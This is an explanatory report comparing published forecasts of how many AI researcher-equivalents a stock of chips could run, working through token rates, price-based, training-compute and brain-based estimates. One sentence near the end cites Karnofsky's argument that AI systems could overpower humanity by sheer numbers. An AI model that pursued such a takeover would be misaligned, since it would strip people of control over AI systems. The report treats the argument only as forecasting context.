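# How many AI researchers a stock of chips could run: the published estimates compared

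## What a researcher-equivalent is and how chips are converted into researchers

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the output of one human AI researcher. Forecasters use it to estimate how much research labour a stock of AI chips could supply once AI systems can do the job. Their estimates differ widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents on the chips of 2027 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected the leading AI company to run about 300,000 copies of its research model in early 2027. An older method, which divides the computing power of the chips by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers for the hardware OpenAI had in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How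 many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025).

The highest of these figures is about a thousand times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from fleet size, since Aschenbrenner assumed tens of millions of chips and the other two counts cover a single company. But a good deal of it comes from different definitions of "researcher" and from one or two conversion factors that forecasters mostly chose by intuition.

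People usually want this number because AI may speed up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that soon after AI systems can automate the work, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that AI progress will then be much faster. The human workforce is small. Aschenbrenner put the research staff of a leading lab at a few hundred people, and Epoch AI put the whole staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Anyone drafting a limit on AI research also needs to know how many chips it takes to match a given number of researchers. If a few thousand chips can do the work of a laboratory, a rule that covers only the largest data centres leaves a lot of research capacity unregulated.

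### From chips to tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to produce tokens is called inference. One chip, or a group of linked chips, can run many copies of a model at once, each working on its own task. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all the copies.

Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter. Active parameters are the internal numbers the model uses to produce that token, and in many models they are only a fraction of the total. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP.

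An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion FLOP per token, so the chip should produce 5,000 tokens a second. In practice it produces far fewer, because for every new token it has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory, and its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses between 5% and 30% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. At 10%, the H100 produces 500 tokens a second.

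Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. A newer Nvidia chip that does 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second counts as 2.5 H100e. The unit suits training better than inference because it leaves out memory. Dean defines H100e this way and calls it a strong proxy for inference, but uses memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) to count research agents. Dean forecasts an in-house inference chip for 2027 that equals 100 H100s in arithmetic speed and 200 in bandwidth.

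That discrepancy has already shown up in real fleets. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. An old estimate scaled up by H100e alone would have been too low by a factor of nearly 1.8 after one year. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The published forecasts predate this index, and most count in H100e or in units of the H100's predecessor, the A100.

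### The identity behind the estimates

Nearly every estimate, whatever it starts from, comes down to one line:

**researchers = chips × share used for research agents × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per researcher**

Suppose a company has 1 million H100e and gives a tenth of them to research agents. If each chip produces 500 tokens a second, those 100,000 chips produce 50 million tokens a second. If a human researcher thinks at 10 tokens a second, the chips are equivalent to 5 million researchers working day and night.

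The same calculation can also convert a number of researchers into a number of chips. With the same invented numbers, 10,000 of these researchers working around the clock need 100,000 tokens a second, the output of 200 chips. If the company gives the agents only a tenth of its chips, it has to own 2,000. These chip counts are small because the example assumes that a model with 100 billion active parameters can do a researcher's job. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need about ten times as many chips.

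Price-based estimates get tokens per chip by multiplying the number of tokens a dollar buys by the hourly price of a chip. Memory-based estimates calculate it from memory bandwidth. The brain method doesn't use tokens and instead divides the chips' FLOP per second by the brain's, which Epoch AI puts at 10^15. By that figure, one H100 running at full capacity equals one person, so the 100,000 chips in the example equal at most 100,000 researchers instead of 5 million.

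The share of chips used to run agents deserves more attention than it gets. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so chips that run agents are unavailable for experiments. Aschenbrenner gives half the fleet to agents and reserves the other half for experiments. Dean gives agents 6%, reasoning that a company with abundant research labour but too little compute for experiments would gain nothing from more labour. This roughly eightfold difference reflects differing judgements about how research works more than any fact about chips.

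### How fast a human thinks, in tokens

The last term of the identity, the human token rate, is the oddest because people don't think in tokens. The forecasters still needed a number for it, and between them they used three or four different ones.

Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, which he described as a rough order-of-magnitude figure, and invited readers to consider their own internal monologue. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute, reasoning that a count of spoken or written words would be too low because people think a lot more than they speak or write. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had used the same rate in a 2023 forecast. Tom Davidson, who models how fast AI could improve once it does its own research, has sometimes used 10 words a second and sometimes 10 tokens a second. Dean's summary equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking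 speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. Elsewhere in the same forecast, 230 tokens a second is "around 20x" human speed, which implies 11 or 12 tokens a second, or fewer than 9 words.

The differences look like quibbles until they go through the division. Applied to the example fleet, with its 50 million tokens a second, they give:

| Human token rate | Used by | Tokens per second | Researchers on the example fleet |
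|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute | Aschenbrenner | 1.7 | 30 million |
| 380 words a minute | Epoch AI, Steinhardt | 8.4 | 5.9 million |
| 10 tokens a second | Davidson | 10 | 5 million |
| 10 words a second | Dean, Davidson | 13.3 | 3.75 million |

The choice of rate changes the answer eightfold, with the same chips and the same model. Aschenbrenner's rate is the outlier at 75 words a minute, about half the pace of ordinary conversation, which seems slow for an inner monologue. Using Epoch AI's rate would reduce Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers to about 20 million. The other three rates are within a factor of 1.6 of each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because all three are based on the assumption that human thought is a stream of words, and none measures how much research a word of thought produces.

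### Four things called a researcher

Two forecasters who agree on every term of the identity can still report different numbers for the same fleet, because they count different things. Suppose each copy of the model in the example fleet writes 50 tokens a second, and a human thinks at 10 tokens a second.

The fleet then runs 50 million / 50 = 1 million **copies**. Dean reports this count and lists the speed separately.

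Each copy writes at five times human speed, so the 1 million copies amount to 5 million **round-the-clock equivalents**, each matching one human who thinks 24 hours a day. The identity gives this number directly when the human rate is in tokens per second. Aschenbrenner's main figure is in round-the-clock equivalents.

But people don't work 24 hours a day. The 5 million are equivalent to 15 million people who work eight hours every day, or 21 million who work full time, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40. Li and Bye (2026) make the second conversion in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They count each continuously running session, or copy, as one agent, and convert 1.9 billion agents on a cheap model into the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees, a ratio of 4.2 (168 divided by 40). They adjust only for hours, not for speed, and note that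 agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies.

The fourth count measures **completed work**. Suppose a job takes a person one hour, or 36,000 tokens of thought at 10 tokens a second, and the model uses 360,000 tokens on it. The fleet's 15 million eight-hour workers then finish only as much as 1.5 million people would. The tenfold ratio is invented but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that, on software tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 30,000. For translation, however, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

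The calculations so far convert the same fleet of chips into 1 million, 5 million, 15 or 21 million, and 1.5 million researchers. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

It is easy to confuse the number of copies running with the number of humans they could match in output, and Aschenbrenner seems to have done so. A company can run fewer copies at a higher speed, though this lowers total output. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from Steinhardt that k³ copies can be replaced by one copy running k² times as fast. With k equal to 5, one fast copy replaces 125 ordinary ones, and a model that ran at 5 times human speed now runs at 125 times. Aschenbrenner concludes that the fleet could run about 1 million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. That follows if the original 100 million are copies, each already running at 5 times human speed. But the main calculation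 divides the fleet's tokens by one human's tokens, so the 100 million figure already includes the speed. It corresponds to 20 million copies, which could be replaced by about 160,000 fast ones.

Of the four counts, completed work bears most directly on whether AI research would speed up, but it is also the hardest to obtain. It requires measuring an AI and a human on the same task, and it applies only to tasks the AI can finish. Epoch AI cautions that its digital workers could not replace an equal number of people in their jobs. Research that takes a human team months may need far more tokens per human hour than a one-hour debugging job, or it may need fewer.

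Prices for AI services suggest how much token output and finished work can diverge. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices from about 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, the price of a token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, used up extra tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. A forecaster who held the human token rate fixed and followed the token price would have estimated that a dollar bought roughly twice as many researchers after a year, even though it bought no more finished tasks.

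## Estimates from the price of tokens and of computing

Forecasters can estimate the number of AI researchers by dividing the money a company can spend on computing in an hour by the price of an hour of research. They don't need to know how large a future model will be or how fast a future chip will run. Aschenbrenner got 100 million researchers for 2027 this way, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, got 20,000 for roughly the same date. These figures are near the top and bottom of the published range.

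### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

The calculation is in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024. It starts with a fleet of "10s of millions" of chips, each equal to an Nvidia A100. Aschenbrenner expected training clusters alone to pass 10 million A100-equivalents by 2027 and the fleets used for inference to be much larger. The rest is a chain of conversions:

1. An A100-equivalent costs about $1 an hour.
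2. OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, its leading model a few months earlier, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
3. Tens of millions of chips, at $1 an hour each and 33,000 tokens per dollar, produce about 1 trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 tokens an hour.
5. A trillion divided by 6,000 gives about 200 million round-the-clock equivalents.
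6. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The footnote doesn't specify the size of the fleet, but a trillion tokens an hour requires 30 million chips. Without rounding, the last two results are 167 million and 83 million.

Aschenbrenner's estimate implies a price of $0.18 an hour for each AI researcher, based on 6,000 tokens an hour at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens. Running one continuously for a year would cost about $1,600. Half the fleet costs $15 million an hour, which would pay for about 83 million researchers.

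The token price dates from 2024, while the AI researchers would be much stronger models from 2027. Aschenbrenner assumed that a token from the best available model would still cost about the same. One of his two reasons was the record of past prices. GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the price.

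The other reason came from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which the best size for a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. If effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows 10,000-fold, the model becomes 100 times larger and each token takes 100 times as much computing. But Aschenbrenner attributed about half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, to better algorithms, which is a factor of 100 in this example. If those algorithms also reduce the computing needed for inference by a factor of 100, the two effects cancel. Aschenbrenner conceded that efficiency gains in training don't always carry over to inference, but thought there were enough separate gains in inference to make the assumption reasonable.

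So far it has held up well. In a November 2026 revision of the price indices, Zhu found that the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. Developers of closed models rarely changed a list price after launch, and buyers got more for their money mainly because new models were better.

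The 6,000 tokens are harder to defend, because the rate of 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner used to price a human stays the same however many tokens a model needs to finish the work. He expected future models to use more tokens on each problem, and mistakenly thought the rate already allowed for this. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software work that takes a human an hour. With that many tokens, the price of an hour's work rises from $0.18 to between $3 and $30, and the same $15 million an hour pays for 500,000 to 5 million researchers.

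Aschenbrenner also leaves out the output lost when he trades copies for speed to get 1 million researchers at about 100 times human speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, this trade should cut the fleet's total output by a factor of five, which raises the price of a researcher-hour to about $0.90.

### Greenblatt's 20,000

Greenblatt made the estimate at the end of 2024, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that appeared able to trade extra computing at the time of use for better answers. The argument is in the title, *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. The calculation, which Greenblatt called "low-effort", goes like this:

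1. An AI company has $15 million worth of computing an hour.
2. A top human expert costs $300 an hour.
3. The first AI to match that expert costs ten times as much, or $3,000 for each hour of expert work.
4. $15 million divided by $3,000 gives 5,000 AI experts running at any moment.
5. The AI can work about four hours for every hour that a human employee works, so the 5,000 do the work of 20,000 people.

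The $15 million comes from OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, which was about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. Greenblatt assumed that spending would triple every year for three years, which multiplies it by 27. The tripling comes from Epoch AI's estimate that total compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, which Greenblatt divided by about 1.5 to remove improvements in hardware. Greenblatt also considered annual growth factors of 2.4 and 3.4, which would give roughly 10,500 and 30,000 researchers, so the growth rate doesn't explain why the answer is small.

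The tenfold cost has a much larger effect. Earlier forecasters, including Davidson, had reasoned that the computing used to train a frontier model could afterwards run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. Greenblatt objected that developers may build expert-level AI before they can run it cheaply. If a model does better when it works longer on a problem, a developer can use a great deal of inference to raise a weaker model to the level of a top expert. The first expert-level AI would then be expensive to run, and a company could afford few copies.

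In line with this argument, Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, lets the model do harder tasks largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. The developer pays for training once, but the longer outputs cost money every time someone uses the model.

The factor of ten is an assumption. If an AI expert cost the same as a human one, Greenblatt's budget would pay for 200,000, and at a tenth of the human cost it would pay for 2 million. A company also might not want to run 20,000 researchers at ten times the human price. Greenblatt noted that it might get more done by spending less inference on each task and completing more tasks. The 20,000 is therefore the number a company could run if it chose to spend all its computing on researchers at ten times the human price.

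Greenblatt didn't expect the scarcity to last. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini about a year and a half after GPT-4, and it was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, a 20-fold improvement a year. Greenblatt acknowledged picking a striking example, but expected AI systems to speed up the research that makes models cheaper. With a 50-fold improvement a year, 20,000 AI researchers would become 1 million after one year.

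### The same budget at two prices

Despite the different routes, both forecasters have about $15 million an hour to spend on researchers.

| | Aschenbrenner | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Money for researchers | $15 million an hour | $15 million an hour |
| Where it comes from | Half of 30 million chips at $1 an hour | OpenAI's 2024 spending, multiplied by 27 |
| Price of a researcher-hour | $0.18 | $3,000 |
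| Round-the-clock equivalents | 83 million | 5,000 |
| Conversion to human working hours | None | Multiplied by 4 |
| Headline figure | 100 million | 20,000 |

Greenblatt's researcher-hour costs about 16,700 times as much as Aschenbrenner's (4.2 orders of magnitude). Their headline figures differ by a factor of only 5,000 (3.7 orders of magnitude) because Greenblatt multiplied 5,000 by four to account for working hours, and Aschenbrenner rounded 83 million up to 100 million. The figures before these adjustments, 5,000 and 83 million, are the better ones to compare.

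The budgets match partly by luck. Aschenbrenner set aside half the fleet for experiments, while Greenblatt assigned all of it to researchers, with nothing left for experiments, training or paying customers. If Greenblatt had held back half, the answer would have been 10,000.

Spending of $15 million an hour, or about $131 billion a year, looks reasonable as a forecast for one company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour. Greenblatt's tripling implies $5.1 million an hour for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling.

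The two forecasters also had fairly similar researchers in mind. Greenblatt meant an AI at least as capable as top human experts. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's most accomplished researchers. Someone replying to Greenblatt objected that "human equivalents" is a misleading unit when an AI is far better at some parts of research than at others. Greenblatt answered that an AI that beats experts at nearly everything can replace them everywhere, so the count is at least a lower bound. His argument applies to both estimates, but not to the agents now on sale.

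Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much computing an hour of expert research takes. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, Greenblatt's $3,000 would buy 100 million tokens, while Aschenbrenner's estimate is 6,000 tokens. Neither measured the amount: Aschenbrenner based his figure on introspection about human thought, and Greenblatt derived his from a guess about what the first expert-level AI would cost.

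### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

If prices fall fast enough, both could be right at different dates. Emberson and Roodman (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this in *The plunging price of thought*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

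Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the same research. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

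Greenblatt's expert-level AI would be new, so the early rate applies. If the decline slows evenly over those two years, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year. Greenblatt's 20,000 researchers would become roughly 750,000 on an unchanged budget and 2.2 million on a tripled one, which is close to the "millions" Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt later suggested in the comments that the situation might last three months or less, which is harder to support. Even the fastest decline in these data cuts the price only threefold in three months, so the AI would still cost over three times as much as the human expert, unless AI systems had by then sped up the research that lowers costs.

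Other measures of AI prices show much slower declines. The table applies several rates to Greenblatt's starting point, with the budget held constant.

| Rate of decline | Price falls per year by a factor of | 20,000 researchers after one year become | Years from $3,000 to $0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: list prices adjusted for capability | 1.7 | 33,000 | 19 |
| Zhang and colleagues: marketplace prices adjusted for capability | 3.3 | 67,000 | 8 |
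| Emberson and Roodman: average for a fixed score | 13 | 260,000 | 3.8 |
| Greenblatt: assumed rate | 50 | 1 million | 2.5 |
| Roodman and Bye: initial rate for a new score | 75 | 1.5 million | 2.3 |

The bottom row overstates the speed, because Roodman and Bye found that the initial rate doesn't last. With their slowdown included, the price would take about four and a half years to reach $0.18.

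Zhu and Zhang and colleagues estimate how the price of a token changes across the market after adjusting for capability. Emberson and Roodman look only for the cheapest way to reach a given score, and they include the number of tokens the model uses. Their measure suits this question best because a company that wants as many researchers as possible will also look for the cheapest model that can do the job. It would be more suitable if the benchmarks resembled research. A multiple-choice question is a short task with a known answer, while a research project involves failed runs, debugging and decisions about what to try next.

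A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary made a similar objection. Finished work in a business also requires retries, software to guide the model, checks on its output and a person to approve the result. The commenter expected the price of all this to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Zhu's data can't rule out a steep fall in the price of finished work. The November 2026 revision lowers the estimated yearly fall in the quality-adjusted token price from 0.73 log points to 0.51, or about 40%. It also makes a weaker claim about completed tasks, finding no established decline in their price. But Zhu had token counts only from mid-2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months. The task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study.

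### What an hour of agent work costs in 2026

AI agents that work on long tasks are now on sale, so their prices offer a check on both forecasts. Epoch AI's estimates of the agent population imply a price of about $50 per agent-hour. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of this computing would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices, which are what developers charge customers who connect their own software to the models. A fifth of the agents is 6 to 12 million, each running 8,760 hours a year, which gives the $50 figure.

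A price of $50 an hour per agent is about 280 times Aschenbrenner's and a sixtieth of Greenblatt's. At that price, a budget of $15 million an hour pays for 300,000 agents, which together work as many hours as about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's figures on its staff give a similar price. According to 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, the median researcher there used over $600 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, up from $162 in July. The top tenth each used over $7,000 a day. Average use was therefore at least $940 a day, even if everyone below the median used nothing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the same period. If an agent-workday is eight hours, an agent-hour costs at least $38.

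Aschenbrenner's price looks far too low beside these figures. At $0.18 an hour, the median researcher's $600 a day would buy over 3,300 hours of research, the output of more than 400 full-time colleagues. At Greenblatt's $3,000 an hour, it would buy 12 minutes. This doesn't show that Greenblatt's price was too high, because no one yet sells what he was pricing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's system as a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and nobody knows how many agent-hours an hour of that researcher's work will take.

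The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of research because it doesn't show how many tokens the work will take. Quartz (2026) reported on a Stanford study in which coding agents used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. An agent plans, runs tools, reads the results and tries again, and the customer pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### API prices and the cost of running chips

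An AI company running its own AI researchers pays for chips, buildings and electricity, not for tokens at API prices. OpenAI's $600 a day is the value of the tokens at public prices, and the company's actual cost is unknown.

If Li and Bye's estimate of how many agents the chips can run is right, the API price must be many times the cost of the hardware. At $50 an hour, all those agents would bring in $13 trillion to $26 trillion a year, while they put the industry's spending on chips and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At a tenth of the price, or $5 an hour, $15 million would run 3 million agents for an hour instead of 300,000.

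Aschenbrenner values chips at their rental cost and tokens at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, which implies that an A100 produces only about nine tokens a second. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's arithmetic speed, so at 10% utilisation it should produce about 150 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active parameters. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4 Turbo's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from profit and how much from a larger model. If the price included any profit, Aschenbrenner undercounted the tokens the fleet could produce. This error partly offsets the much larger one in the tokens needed per hour of research.

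Margins also affect the evidence on falling prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall so quickly at first because a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company running its own model never pays that premium, so its costs may fall more slowly than the 75-fold rate. List prices can also overstate what customers pay, because, as Zhu points out, they leave out discounts for large customers, for work done in batches and for text the model has already processed. The last discount could matter a lot for agents, which constantly reread the same text.

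Cost is the right measure for counting how many researchers a stock of chips could run. The API price also matters for predicting how many a company will run, because when customers want more computing than the company has, it gives up $50 in sales for every agent-hour it keeps for its own research.

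## Estimates from training compute and from the human brain

When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Forecasters can therefore estimate how many AI researchers a company could run without knowing its budget or the price of a token. They work out how much computing the training run took and how much work the same chips could do running the finished model. Tom Davidson used this method in 2023 to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Jacob Steinhardt forecast that the computing needed to train a leading model in 2030 would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed.

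The final training run gives only a minimum for the number of chips a company has, because the company also needs chips for experiments and customers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Estimating OpenAI's stock of chips from these final runs would therefore give the false impression that it had shrunk.

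### Why one training run pays for so much work

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, against 2 for each token the finished model writes, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes twice as much arithmetic as processing the token. A model with N active parameters and D tokens of training data therefore costs 6ND FLOP to train and 2N FLOP per token to run. Dividing the first by the second gives:

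**tokens a company can generate for the cost of training = 3 × tokens of training data**

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. The compute used for training would therefore be enough to generate about 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion in its training data.

The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training data matters. If a human-year is a year of thinking at 10 tokens a second, day and night, it comes to about 315 million tokens. The compute used to train a model on a trillion tokens could then run it for about 9,500 human-years.

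The forecasts rise so steeply for later models because training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the best model size and the best amount of training data both grow with the square root of training compute. With 100 times as much training compute, each copy therefore takes ten times as much compute to run, but the training compute is enough for ten times as many human-years.

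A human-year is an amount of work, so the number of workers is the number of human-years divided by the length of the training run in years. For example, if a training run uses 95,000 human-years of compute in 115 days, its chips could run about 300,000 workers at once. Spreading the same compute over a year would take about a third as many chips, which could run only 95,000 workers.

### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

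Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had no official figures for GPT-4 and inferred almost everything from its estimated training compute:

1. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over about 115 days, so its chips did about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
2. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, that much computing suits a model with about 500 billion parameters.
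3. Such a model needs 10^12 FLOP per token.
4. The chips can therefore produce 3 million tokens a second.
5. At 10 tokens a second each, that is 300,000 copies.

Davidson starts from the speed the chips achieved during training. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the training fleet had about 24,000 A100s with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so Davidson's speed is about 42% of the peak. His estimate amounts to 12 or 13 copies per chip. Chips rarely run that close to their peak during inference. The same fleet could run only 72,000 copies at 10% of its peak, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range.

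An error in the other direction offsets most of this. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.76 trillion parameters but uses perhaps a tenth of them for any one token, which reduces the compute per token from 10^12 FLOP to about 3.5 × 10^11. With both corrections, the count is about 200,000, or between 100,000 and 600,000 across Epoch AI's whole range for inference. Davidson's estimate is fairly accurate as a count of copies writing at human speed, but none of those copies could do a researcher's job.

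For later models, Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Davidson repeated these figures in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). Davidson's GPT-5 would have taken 100 times the training compute of GPT-4, but OpenAI used less compute for the real GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods that got better results with less compute. Davidson's figures are therefore better read as estimates for models trained with 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP than as estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-6.

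### Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work

Steinhardt's forecast, also from 2023, describes an imaginary "GPT2030". It starts from GPT-3 and a human rate of 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute:

1. GPT-3's training budget would pay for 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 human-years.
2. A leading model in 2030 takes 10^28 FLOP to train, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3. The amount of data grows with the square root of that, about 180-fold, which gives 620,000 human-years.
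3. GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget by the Chinchilla rule, and had correspondingly too little data. Correcting this gives 2.5 million.
4. Developers may run short of text, so Steinhardt lowered the 180-fold growth to about 100-fold and arrived at 1.8 million, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

The last step is slightly off, since 3,400 × 4 × 100 is 1.36 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. Steinhardt's worst case for data was 8-fold growth, if developers could use only high-quality text. His best case was 300-fold, if they made synthetic data, because generating and filtering it would nearly triple the computing behind each training token without increasing the computing needed to run the finished model.

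Steinhardt's estimate of the training run's size now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 20 times his figure, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the square-root rule, a run of that size would raise his forecast to about 8 million human-years, which is still within his range.

The number of workers this represents depends on the length of the training run. Steinhardt allowed up to 1.2 years, which gives the equivalent of 1.5 million people working around the clock. A 100-day run, a common length for frontier models, gives 6.6 million. In Steinhardt's best-known version, 1.8 million copies, each working at five times human speed, finish all the work in 2.4 months. That requires enough chips to have trained the model in 2.4 months, and it would match about 39 million people working 2,000 hours a year.

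Steinhardt called the system a "sped-up worker" and warned against thinking of it as a sped-up human. He expected it to write code and run experiments by itself, but to need a reset or human feedback after several days' worth of work. He expected graduate students and scientists to still choose the direction. His 1.8 million human-years are therefore years of work by skilled assistants, while Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner counted complete researchers.

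### Trading copies for speed

The forecast is also the source of Aschenbrenner's rule that a company can trade k³ copies for one that is k² times as fast. Spreading each layer of the model over more chips makes a copy write faster, because each chip has a smaller piece to read from memory. But each chip also does less arithmetic for every byte it moves, so beyond a certain point the fleet's total output falls, by a factor of k in Steinhardt's estimate.

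With k equal to 5, a fleet of 1.8 million copies at five times human speed becomes 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. In his own example, Steinhardt mistakenly reduced the number of copies only fivefold, to 360,000, and had them complete 360,000 human-years of work in three days. By his rule, the 14,400 copies would complete 14,400 human-years in three days and would need 2.4 months to complete 360,000. Trading copies for speed makes sense mainly for a company that wants to finish one line of research quickly.

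Steinhardt thought the rule would hold for speed-ups of at least 100-fold. In his example, a company could split GPT-3's largest matrices across 576 A100s instead of the usual eight. In theory that makes the model 72 times as fast, but he guessed 30 times after overheads. Newer chips allow smaller speed-ups because their arithmetic has improved faster than their memory. Steinhardt's measure of the highest efficient speed falls by a factor of 12 between the A100 and the H100, but his figure for the H100's arithmetic speed was about twice its 16-bit speed. With the 16-bit figure, the measure falls by a factor of three.

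### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), where he argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training would therefore provide 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He took both numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute future AI will need partly from the computing power of the brain.

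The estimates are easier to compare when each is expressed as the computing needed to run one human equivalent:

| Estimate | Training run, FLOP | FLOP per second per human equivalent | Human-years per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 3,400 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^13 | 95,000 |
| Steinhardt, model of 2030 | 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.8 million |
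| Davidson, "GPT-6" | 3 × 10^29 | 10^15 | 9.5 million |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |

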